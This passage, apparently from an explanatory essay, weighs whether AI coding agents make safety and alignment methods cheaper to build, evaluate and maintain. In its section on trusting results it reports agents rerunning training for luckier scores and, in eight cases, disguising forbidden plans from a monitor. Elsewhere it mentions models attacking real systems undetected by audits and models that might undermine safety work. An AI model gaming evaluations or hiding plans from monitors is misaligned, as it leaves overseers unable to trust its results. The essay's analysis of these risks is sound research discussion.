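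Cheaper compatibility work would matter most to small developers. In the earlier example, a start-up paid $5 million for engineers and $1 million for extra compute. If agents cut the engineering cost by 80%, the start-up's total would fall from $6 million to $2 million. For the large developer with $100 million of overhead, the total would fall only from $105 million to $101 million. Chen and colleagues have also released their software, so a small developer could use it instead of building its own.

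Agents may not make evaluation much less work. They can write tests and read transcripts, but they can't reduce the number of training runs needed to distinguish a small effect from chance. Anthropic expects that evaluation could replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. Having many more candidates could even increase the work needed to find one that works. In the earlier example, each attempt took 20 engineer-weeks and one method in five worked, so finding a working method took 100 engineer-weeks. If building is half of each attempt and agents cut that half to one week, the total falls to 55. But if agents also propose so many weak methods that only one in ten works, it rises to 110.

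Developers also have to trust the results. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent had retrained the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of these became a winning method. The tests can also miss serious problems. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed when they attacked real systems.

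AI-written code could make the added complexity worse. The agents' methods became more complicated during each run. Later methods also scored higher, but when Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. AlphaEvolve's final probe had complicated extra components, and late in the search its programs contained strange comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". An engineer who has to repair such code a year later may not know which parts matter. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found that the coding tool Cursor sped up open-source projects in the short term but made their code more complex in the long term. If each method takes less work to add, developers may also add more methods and have more interactions to check.

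### Maintenance when AI systems do the work

AI could make maintenance easier or harder. Claude has already done some of it well. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates this would normally have taken two to three days. But a crash is much easier to notice than a failed safeguard.

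Redwood Research worries that mistakes like Anthropic's exposure of the chain of thought to its reward code will become more likely as AI systems take over development. It argues that current models mainly try to do well in ways that someone might check, so they could easily miss a fault nobody asked them to look for. Future models might deliberately undermine safety work. People would also be supervising much more AI work at once, with less attention for each part.

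One counterargument is that AI agents can also do the checking. They could run Redwood's proposed test of reward code on every environment and again after every edit, including when engineers might skip it out of boredom or to work on a more urgent project.

But the checks have to improve as the amount of work grows. If agents allowed a company to build 3,000 environments instead of 300, and 1% of them exposed the reasoning, it would have 30 faulty environments instead of three. An automated check would have to catch 90% of those to bring the number back to three. That seems achievable for a known fault with a precise test, but much harder for an unknown one, especially if the model that checks an environment has the same blind spots as the model that built it.

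AI-written code reduces the work of writing checks, but a company still has to make someone responsible for deciding which properties to check and for responding when a check fails. Redwood praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training, and has heard that some OpenAI staff put a lot of continuing effort into this.

### Whether methods now reach production sooner

There is little public evidence that safety methods now reach production faster. Anthropic had its new evaluation classifier in use 39 days after starting its review in July 2026, whereas its first Constitutional Classifiers took about four months to go from paper to product. AI-written code may have helped, but by then the company also had more than a year's experience with classifiers and was under much more pressure.

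The alignment methods that developers are known to have adopted since late 2025 don't settle whether AI-written code removes the engineering cost. In-house teams worked on both activation probes and Anthropic's documents about aligned AI, so neither is a clear case of a developer adopting a neglected outside method because coding agents had made it easy to install.
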